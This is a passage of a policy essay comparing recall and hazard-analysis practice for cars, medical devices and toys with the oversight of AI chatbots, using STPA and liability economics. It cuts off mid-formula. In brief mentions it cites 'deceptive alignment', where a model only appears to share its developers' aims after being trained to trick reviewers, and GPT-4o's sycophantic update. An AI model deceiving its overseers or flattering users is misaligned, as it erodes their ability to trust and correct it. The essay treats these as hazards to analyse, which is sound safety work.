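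On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency knew about happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix. Most of the incidents Austin counted up to January happened before the fix was fully installed, so NHTSA presumably has records of later incidents or of incidents in other cities. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency hasn't published its total.

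Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can only issue a citation if somebody sees or films the violation. The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy failed. NHTSA opened it almost a year after Waymo had updated the last car, which shows how slowly official checks can move compared with software.

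### Crash reports

NHTSA can look for defects without waiting for companies to admit them. Since June 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system such as Autopilot, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes.

The agency loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving a driver assistance system just because the car was towed, and they must report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies had complained about paperwork for trivial crashes, and some of the cuts are reasonable. But a crash that damages a car badly enough to need towing might have killed someone in slightly different circumstances,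 so the agency has probably lost some useful warnings.

When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day. On 28 January it filed the report that the order required, according to NHTSA (2026).

These reports have already helped NHTSA check a remedy. Most of the 20 crashes in the Tesla query reached the agency through the standing order. Comparing companies is harder, because a company with better monitoring can look more dangerous. Some cars send crash data to their maker automatically, while other makers may learn of a crash only when an owner complains.

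The order wouldn't have revealed the school bus problem, because the cars didn't hit anyone. The evidence came mostly from cameras on the buses, which recorded every passing vehicle, whoever made it. The school district owned the footage. Nobody has an equivalent record of private conversations with chatbots.

### How a medical device gets permission

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Suppose a company makes a program that reads chest X-rays and alerts a doctor to a possible collapsed lung. If a similar program is already on the market, the company can seek clearance through the 510(k) pathway. It has to show that its program is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, meaning that it has the same purpose and that any technical differences don't make it less safe or effective. A comparison on stored X-rays might be enough, and the FDA doesn't generally require the company to try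 the program on new patients first.

If no similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use a route called De Novo, which requires evidence that the new device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices, such as many implants, need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

Nearly all AI devices go through clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how weak evidence can pass from one clearance to the next. The X-ray program's maker compares it with an older program, whose maker had compared it with a still older one, and perhaps nobody ever tested whether patients did better with any of them. The comparison is still useful because the FDA sees data on how each program performs, but it can't reveal a hazard that both devices share.

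The route also affects who can sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that full approval protects a device's maker from most product liability claims under state law, while clearance doesn't. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, in The Regulatory Review, describes the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey's argument that lawsuits are valuable partly because they bring out information about risks. She would let a claim against an approved device go ahead if the plaintiff presented evidence of a risk that the FDA hadn't weighed. Without an exception like this, strict review before sale can make it harder for people to learn about harm afterwards through lawsuits.

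### Agreeing updates in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, which may keep the same design for years, but works badly for an AI model that its developer could improve every few months. It may also discourage the developer from fixing known weaknesses.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application. If the agency authorises it, the maker can make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts, which might look like this for the X-ray program:

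- **Planned changes.** The maker will retrain the model so that it can read images from two more brands of scanner.
- **Method.** It will collect images from at least five hospitals, keep some of them out of training, and release the new version only if it finds 95% of collapsed lungs in those images and does no worse on the old scanners.
- **Impact assessment.** Retraining could make the program miss small collapses that it used to catch, so the maker will test those separately.

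The numbers are invented, but the important feature is that the maker commits to a pass mark before it knows the result. OpenAI had no such commitment to settle the disagreement between its expert testers and its trial users about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). The changes must also stay within the device's intended use (Healthcare Dive), so the X-ray program's maker would need a new submission to add lung cancer detection.

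The agency reviews the plan but normally doesn't review each update before release. A maker could collect easy images or misreport its results, much as some toy laboratories have issued false reports. Still, an inspector can check what the maker did against a specific plan.

### Recalls of AI devices

Permission before sale didn't prevent early recalls of AI medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. The study counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately, so those 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

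Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, which the researchers describe as about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same pathway. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, and the researchers estimate that only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall that soon. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because many AI devices were new. If a device cleared in early 2024 was recalled before the study ended, the recall was necessarily an early one.

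Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, on either past patient data or new patients, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices whose summaries did report it. That figure is after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

That doesn't show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies may skip validation for kinds of device that are more likely to fail for other reasons. Some may have validated a device but not mentioned it in the public summary. A recall also requires someone to find the fault and act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. This could reflect rushed launches, as the researchers suggest, or larger sales and more careful reporting. The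 study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company that fixed faults through those updates would look safer than one that issued recalls.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar but less certain pattern. Of the 903 devices it followed up to August 2024, 43 had recalls, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

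Most of that threefold gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences. In their model, a typical device without a study had a 4.9% chance of recall in its first year, compared with 3.7% for one with a study, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Including hardware mattered much more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of the stand-alone programs. Some of these recalls may therefore have had little to do with AI.

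The model adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor validation leads to recalls by causing such problems, the adjustment also hides part of validation's effect. The two studies use largely the same FDA records, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Clinical validation probably does reduce recalls, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies better evidence. An expiring clearance would let a useful device reach hospitals early while giving its maker a strong reason to finish the research.

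### What a chatbot patch lacks

The table sets the duties for cars and medical devices beside those for a general chatbot in the United States.

| | Cars | Medical devices | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the defect | The maker reports it and NHTSA publishes the report | The FDA lists recalls in a public database | The developer chooses |
| Named remedy | The recall report must describe it | The maker sets it out in its recall plan | The developer chooses |
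| Outside check on the remedy | NHTSA can open a recall query | The FDA decides when a recall is complete | No regular check |
| Limit on unreviewed changes | No general limit, but the vehicle must still meet federal standards | Significant changes need a new submission or an authorised plan | None |

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was much like a recall report, with dates, a probable cause and a remedy. But nobody could have made the company publish it, and no agency was responsible for checking whether the next version was less sycophantic. Canada's privacy commissioner did roughly what NHTSA does in a recall query when he examined xAI's restrictions on sexualised images, but he could do so only because the images involved personal information. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines might not fall under any comparable authority.

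A public defect notice would be the easiest of these duties to extend to chatbots. It needn't slow the fix, since Waymo repaired its cars before filing the paperwork. It would help other developers look for the same fault and let outsiders count recurrences from a known date. The developer might have to leave out details that would help people get around its filters. As with incident reports, lawmakers would also have to set a threshold to exclude trivial faults.

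Checking a remedy would be harder for a chatbot than for a car. NHTSA can count crashes and buy a car to test, but a chatbot's regulator would need access to conversations or to the developer's own test results. It would also have to work faster than NHTSA has with Tesla, because the developer would probably have replaced the model before a two-year inquiry ended.

Limits on unreviewed change would be the hardest to copy. A change control plan depends on a clearly stated intended use, such as finding collapsed lungs. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, and retraining it for one can affect the others. Its developer could still agree some changes in advance, along with the tests a new version must pass and the results that would trigger a rollback. Those changes would need to include emergency fixes. If OpenAI had needed a week's review before withdrawing its GPT-4o update, hundreds of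 millions of people would have kept using the faulty version for another week.

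## What would a hazard analysis of an AI product look like before release?

A hazard analysis of an AI product would start with the people likely to use it and the state they might be in. CPSC's *Handbook for Manufacturing Safer Consumer Products* (2006), a voluntary staff guide, calls this step a foreseeable use analysis and illustrates it with a snow blower. The operator will probably be tired, cold and untrained. They will be wearing heavy gloves and won't have the instructions with them, and snow may cover the warning label. For a chatbot, the equivalent user might be a 15-year-old awake at two in the morning after a break-up.

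The next step is to look for ways such use could lead to harm. The handbook mentions two methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, which engineers developed for military and space equipment. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits software better.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, a team goes through a product part by part. According to *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the team usually lists what each part should do, how it could fail to do it, the causes, and the effects on the part's surroundings and on the whole product. For the toaster, the part might be the lever and the failure a jam, caused by crumbs in the slide. The bread then stays next to the heating element, and the kitchen may catch fire.

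The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper on the method's use in health care, recommends a team drawn from several disciplines. Fisher-Price's safety committee had no medically trained members, so it would not have met this recommendation.

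Multiplying the scores can give absurd results. Suppose the jammed lever scores 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which makes 108. A rattling crumb tray that scores 2, 9 and 6 also makes 108, so a fire and a rattle get equal priority. The scores are rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy, cautions that experts assign these scores without measuring them directly. Car industry groups in the United States and Germany dropped the multiplied number in 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. Their handbook now uses a table that gives each combination of scores one of three priorities, so a possible fire can rank above a rattle.

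The usual scales also work poorly for AI products. In the radiotherapy report, the lowest occurrence score means a failure rate of 0.01%. For a chatbot with a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. A developer would do better to score the expected number of failures than the rate.

A trained model also has no separate parts like a lever or an axle. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats the training method as the part instead. In its example, the failure is "deceptive alignment", where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the cause is training that rewards answers which trick human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero. That is a reasonable way to record a worry, but nobody has the data to turn "low but not zero" into a meaningful score. FMEA probably works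 better on the ordinary software around a model, such as its filters, its age check and the page that displays a crisis line.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Lunt's *Fault Tree Analysis* uses the example of a fire protection system that fails to respond to a fire. This happens if the water system or the detection system fails. The water system fails if the pump doesn't start or the nozzles are blocked. If either the heat detector or the smoke detector is enough to raise the alarm, detection fails only when both miss the fire.

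The tree shows which combinations of faults are enough to cause the accident. Here, the accident can happen if the pump fails, the nozzles fail, or both detectors fail together, so a spare pump would help more than a third detector. The tree can also be used to calculate how likely the system is to fail. If the pump and the nozzles each fail 1% of the time and each detector misses 5% of fires, both detectors miss 0.25% of fires and the whole system fails about 2.2% of the time.

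That 0.25% is correct only if the detectors fail independently. If they share a power supply, one fault can disable both. The same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot that has two safeguards: a model trained not to encourage self-harm and a filter that checks its replies. If each misses 1% of dangerous conversations independently, both will miss one in 10,000. But slang that confuses the model may confuse the filter too. If the filter misses half of the conversations that the model gets wrong, both fail in one dangerous conversation in 200, which is 50 times as often. A developer can measure that overlap by testing the filter on the conversations that the model gets wrong.

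### STPA and accidents where nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that the older methods assume accidents start with something failing. In one of their counterexamples, a car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The devices and the ferries all worked as designed, but when customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices disabled them, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

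In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a condition of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together, that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart.

In the second step they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. The controllers can be people, software or organisations. Air traffic control instructs pilots, for example, and pilots instruct the aircraft's automatic systems.

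The third step takes each instruction, or control action, and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it causes harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. Often the controller has a false picture of the situation. The Mars Polar Lander's software mistook signals from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the ground.

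Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write in their handbook that in comparisons it has found everything the older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but they give no figures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing of these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for such a small effort, though the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns reliability, not injuries.

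### Design, guard, warn

For each hazard it finds, a company can follow the order of remedies in the ISO/IEC guide: design, then guards, then warnings. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery, 2020) discusses the same order for consumer products. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* explains that guards rank below design changes because people can remove them. It adds that expert witnesses for injured customers often use the order in court to argue that a maker took an easier way out when it should have changed the design.

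With a chatbot, leaving out a feature is a design change, a filter is a guard, and a line saying the chatbot can make mistakes is a warning. Retraining the model usually makes a dangerous reply less likely but not impossible, so it may be wiser to count it as a guard than as a design change.

### A worked example: a companion chatbot for teenagers

The product and figures in this example are invented, and a real analysis would be much longer. A company plans an app in which users aged 13 and over talk to a character of their choice. The character remembers earlier conversations and sends a message when the user has been away. The company earns its money from subscriptions.

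The company wants to prevent three losses:

- **L1:** A user dies or is seriously injured.
- **L2:** A user's mental health, friendships or schooling suffer lasting damage.
- **L3:** Other people see a user's private conversations.

Analysts identify four hazards that could lead to them:

- **H1:** The character carries on with the role-play while the user is in danger of self-harm (L1).
- **H2:** The user relies on the character so much that they withdraw from other people (L1, L2).
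- **H3:** The character has sexual conversations with a minor (L2).
- **H4:** The app stores private conversations where outsiders can reach them (L2, L3).

The rest of the example follows H1. The constraint is that the app must interrupt the role-play and direct the user to human help when there are signs of danger.

The product team, at the top of the control structure, writes the character's instructions and decides when to release a new version. Below the team, a separate program called the monitor reads both sides of each conversation. The monitor can pause the role-play, show ways to get help and alert a human reviewer. The character is below the monitor and talks to the user. Parents can set time limits if they know their child has the app.

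The diagram also shows what information travels back up to the product team. The team learns within hours if people spend less time in the app, but it never learns whether a pause helped anyone. It might therefore make the monitor less sensitive so that fewer users leave, without knowing that this had put some of them in danger. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when it relied on users' approval and had no test for flattery.

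The analysts then take one control action, the monitor's pause, and consider the four ways it could be unsafe:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor doesn't pause when a user is planning self-harm | The user describes the plan as part of the story | The monitor must treat danger inside a story as possibly real | Role-plays written by clinicians, with the danger hidden in the plot |
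| The monitor pauses when the user is safe, and they stop confiding in anyone | It reacts to single words, as in homework on *Romeo and Juliet* | False alarms must stay below a set rate | Harmless conversations about sad subjects |
| The monitor pauses after the character has already encouraged the user | It checks messages in batches to save money | It must check each reply before the user sees it | Delays measured at the busiest time of the evening |
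| The pause ends too soon | The user types that they are fine, and the character has no record of the danger | The warning must carry over into later conversations | Simulated users who deny the problem and return the next day |

A benchmark of single messages might reveal the false alarms and some of the missed danger. It wouldn't reveal the late pause or the early return to role-play, because those depend on timing and on what one program sends to another. The character, the monitor and the memory could each pass their own tests while the app failed.

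The requirements also need numerical limits. Suppose the company decides that the monitor may miss no more than one in 1,000 dangerous conversations. The company would need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous conversations, with no misses, to be 95% confident that it meets that limit. The result would apply only to conversations like the ones in the test, which is a good reason to involve teenagers and clinicians in writing them.

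The order of remedies forces managers to weigh safety against revenue. A notice that the character isn't real is the cheapest measure, but a teenager in crisis will probably ignore it. The monitor is a guard and will sometimes fail. Removing open-ended role-play for under-18s, as Character.AI did in November 2025, would deal with H1 most thoroughly, but customers pay for role-play. The analysis can't settle whether the added safety justifies that loss, but it gives managers a written record of the choice, which makes it harder to say later that nobody had considered it.

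### What the studies found

Most research on hazard analysis for AI consists of demonstrations. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) deliberately chose a harmless product, a chatbot that recommends trails, modelled on one from the hiking service AllTrails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people the chatbot could affect, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o worked through the losses in a few minutes for less than $2, then merged the hazards into 50 under the researchers' supervision.

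One of the 50 was that the chatbot might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions or in a fragile habitat. A test of whether the answers match what users ask for could miss this, since a flooded trail may still fit a request for a short, pretty walk that allows dogs. The researchers also designed a dashboard for staff to watch for problems. When they applied STPA to the dashboard, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would check it regularly, or keep checking it after too many false alarms.

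The researchers admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with about seven to ten hazards, and 50 is a lot for a small team to act on. The researchers also didn't check how many of their hazards occur in real use.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to products with higher stakes in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). One was a program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a baby could still die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much. The researchers also noticed that if a hospital requires doctors to act on the alerts, the program in effect controls the doctors, even though its designers meant it only to advise them.

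In all three of their cases, which also included automatic insulin doses and image generators, they found hazards that could arise when a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. They say conventional STPA doesn't usually consider this kind of cause, because most engineered systems have fixed abilities. A company would therefore have to revisit its analysis after a major update.

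Two other papers identify hazards outside the model's answers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system can behave exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to an accident. It predicts that timing errors will be especially hard to control, because AI can act much faster than the people supervising it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. The hazards it lists include a request to the model that nobody logs and a report emailed with unresolved errors, which testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal.

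None of these studies compared its method with ordinary testing of the same product. They show that the methods can find hazards outside the scope of model tests, but they don't show how many of those hazards matter or how many a good tester would have found anyway.

### Learning from other companies' incidents

A company can also start from what has already gone wrong elsewhere. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that matches planned AI products with past incidents. Tang, Zhang and Huang collected 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies.

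A user describes a product, and GPT-4o classifies it by eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users. The system compares these features and the wording of the description with past incidents, then shows the five closest matches. A language model describes how something similar could happen with the new product, rates the likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests safeguards. For an email marketing tool, the system found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler system that compared only the wording instead found a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user.

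GPT-4o rated RiskLens's match above the simpler system's in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also labelled the examples that the researchers used to train RiskLens, so RiskLens may partly have learned to produce matches that GPT-4o rates highly. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 pairs and reached the same verdict as GPT-4o on 86% of them. This gives the result some support, though a check by an independent safety engineer would have been better.

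The researchers also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, once before using RiskLens and once after. The participants rated their second plan higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. One said the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents gave them something to justify it with. Nobody else rated the plans, and there was no control group to show how much of the improvement came from RiskLens, when most people would probably improve a plan by spending another hour on it.

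The participants' suggestions may be the more useful result. They wanted the system to consider factors such as vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards, and the researchers added 13 features in response. GPT-4o chose the new version over the simple system in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. The increase isn't clear evidence of improvement, because GPT-4o was judging by new criteria drawn from the same participants' comments.

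RiskLens can only draw on failures that became public, and it hasn't been running long enough to show whether its matches predict real incidents. Past incidents are also a weaker guide to new kinds of product. Autonomous agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, made up 1% of the products collected up to October 2024 and 18% of those added by June 2026.

### What AI laboratories do before release

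The leading AI developers do test their models, mainly in the ways shown here:

| Practice | What it involves | Everyday consumer harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Scoring answers to a fixed set of questions | Covers known kinds of harmful reply | Covers dangerous knowledge and skills |
| Red-teaming | People or programs try to provoke failures | Depends on what the testers are told to look for | Often a priority |
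| System card | A published report on a model's tests | Usually covers self-harm and child safety | Usually covered at length |
| Frontier safety framework | A policy on which abilities call for stronger safeguards | Mostly out of scope | The main subject |

Mylius examined how the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe the search for hazards. The frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method. Experts in a workshop may well think of the most important dangers, but without a method they will find it hard to show which parts of the system they considered.

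The frameworks also set a very high threshold for harm. OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that contributed to one teenager's death would fall far below that. The framework concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. There is a good case for giving such dangers their own process, because a company can't safely wait for incidents to learn about them.

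Everyday harms appear in the system cards instead. These typically report how often a model gives an acceptable reply to requests involving self-harm, violence or the sexual exploitation of children. These figures are valuable, but they sort hazards by the content of a reply, so they are less useful for identifying hazards that depend on who the user is, how long they have been talking, or what another company has built around the model, as with the Kumma bear.

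In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and said that emotional reliance needed further study. In October 2025, more than a year later, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests. In STPA terms, OpenAI had identified a hazard in 2024 but hadn't yet turned it into a requirement that a model must meet before release.

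### What EU law requires before release

The EU's AI Act will require something close to a hazard analysis, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and whether the system is likely to affect people under 18. It must then remove or reduce the risks through design where technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users the information they need. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and keep the analysis up to date while the system is in use.

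For most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as choosing job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance. AI that is part of a product already subject to outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through that assessment.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products in August 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Supporters of the delay had a reasonable argument, because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready and companies would have had to guess. But several more generations of models will now reach users before the duties apply.

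These duties wouldn't cover most companion chatbots, whether or not they are postponed. A chatbot could count as high-risk if it infers emotions from a user's voice or face, but normally not if it only reads text. The provider of a text-only chatbot must still tell users that they are talking to an AI, and mustn't exploit their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess "systemic" risks since August 2025. The voluntary code that many of them follow names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only the last is close to the hazards in the worked example, and the code addresses manipulation on a large scale.

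Since December 2024, another EU law, the General Product Safety Regulation, has required makers of consumer products to analyse the risks before sale. It is less clear whether an app with no physical parts counts as a product under that law.

### Can anyone list the hazards of an open-ended product?

People use a general chatbot for almost anything, unlike a toaster, which has one purpose. Sidhu and colleagues note that tests before release check for failures that developers anticipate, in controlled settings, and that real use brings attacks, behaviour and purposes that nobody tested. On this view, a list of hazards would be out of date as soon as the product was released, and watching for problems and fixing them would be a better use of effort.

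Rismani and colleagues ran into this difficulty with image generators. When they tried to analyse general use of such a program, the scope was too vague to tell which hazards anyone could control. They narrowed it to making and publishing a storyboard for a video, and the method worked again. But a general chatbot would need many such analyses, and they would always leave out some uses.

Hong and colleagues reply that calling a consequence unintended means only that nobody anticipated it, not that nobody could have. Analysts also don't have to list every use, because they can start from the losses they want to prevent. A conversation can injure someone in far fewer ways than people have reasons to start one. "The chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves" is the same hazard whether the conversation began with homework or a recipe.

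The best-known failures mostly support this reply. xAI had written down that people might use Grok to make sexual images of others. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. In August 2023, well before such cases were widely reported, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. And it is easy to foresee that a small child might ask a talking toy bear about matches.

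The detailed causes of a hazard are harder to predict than the hazard itself. Anyone could have listed "drives past a stopped school bus" as a hazard of a driverless taxi, but few people would have guessed how a Waymo update would interact with an existing feature to make the cars do this. STPA is designed to find this sort of interaction, but Waymo would have had to repeat the analysis for that update. Even without knowing the cause, Waymo could have tested each new version with simulated school buses, though a test would have caught the fault only if it recreated the traffic conditions that triggered it.

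Hindsight makes the reply look stronger than it is. After almost any failure, somebody can find an expert who predicted it, and a list of 1,159 hazards will include much of what later happens. A fairer test would have analysts list and rank a product's hazards before release, then compare the list with the following year's incidents. The comparisons that Leveson and Thomas mention come closest. In some, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. Nobody seems to have published a test like that for an AI product.

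In the xAI and OpenAI cases, however, a longer list of hazards would have made little difference, because both companies had noticed the hazard and gone ahead anyway, as Fisher-Price did with the Rock 'n Play. For hazards like these, a company needs to set a pass mark in advance, as in the FDA's change control plans, and give somebody the authority to stop the launch.

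## When is fixing a product after incidents enough?

Fixing a product after incidents can be enough if the harm is mild or reversible, someone notices it quickly, and the fix reaches everyone at risk. It also helps if injured people can make the company pay, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for hazards before release, even if no rule requires it.

### Shavell's four conditions

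Economists have studied when the threat of lawsuits can replace safety rules. The best-known analysis, Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984), compares regulation with liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

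A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into mathematics. A company spends *x* on safety. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a company that worries only about lawsuits will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets, which is the most it can pay.

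For example, suppose $20 million of testing would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. The testing prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the company has only $500 million and victims have a 50% chance of suing, the testing reduces the company's expected losses by only $12.5 million. That is less than the testing costs, so the company has no financial reason to do it.

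A regulator could require the testing, but in Shavell's model it can't tell how dangerous each company is. It therefore sets one standard for all companies, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum, somewhat lower than it would need without lawsuits, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more. But if companies are very unlikely to pay damages, liability adds nothing.

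### A toy maker and an AI company

A toy company knows its own design better than the CPSC does, which favours liability. But the agency sees injuries from every company's toys, so it may know more about a hazard that many toys share, such as small parts. Similarly, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that AI developers get information about their models before regulators do and that some of their expertise is hard to pass on. But nobody knows exactly how millions of people will use a new model, so even the developer may not know enough to prevent the harm.

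Mattel, which owns Fisher-Price, can pay for a serious injury, while an online shop that sells magnets may disappear before anyone sues. A large AI developer could compensate a thousand families but probably couldn't pay for the damage from a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent. Governments could make developers buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance would have to be compulsory because a company that could never pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, but can make them less careful otherwise. Insurers can more easily check whether a factory has sprinklers than whether a developer has tested a model well.

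Parents usually know which toy hurt their child, even if few of them report it, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness. If the harm is spread thinly over millions of users, nobody has much reason to sue. In theory, courts could correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if one victim in 20 sues, making the company pay 20 times the harm would restore its incentive to be careful. But courts rarely know how many victims haven't sued, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation.

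The costs of running each system are harder to compare. A regulator has to check companies whether or not they hurt anyone, whereas courts examine a company's precautions only after harm has occurred (Shavell, 2012). But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A toy regulator deals with thousands of companies but can use cheap tests, such as the small-parts cylinder. An AI regulator could concentrate on the handful of companies that develop the most capable models, but it would have trouble keeping up with them. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers make small updates to their models almost every week.

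These conditions suggest that lawsuits could deal with a serious injury to an identifiable person, but that enormous or thinly spread harm needs regulation. Shavell later became more doubtful about lawsuits even for ordinary injuries. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the costs of product liability may outweigh its benefits for many widely sold products, because companies already lose customers if their products hurt people and often have to meet safety regulations. That argument is weaker for chatbots, since users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in trials and few US safety rules cover what a chatbot may say.

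### A simple model of exposure

A rough formula shows how much exposure to a hazard builds up before the company has fully corrected it:

exposure = *U* × (*T* + (1 − *c*) × *L*)

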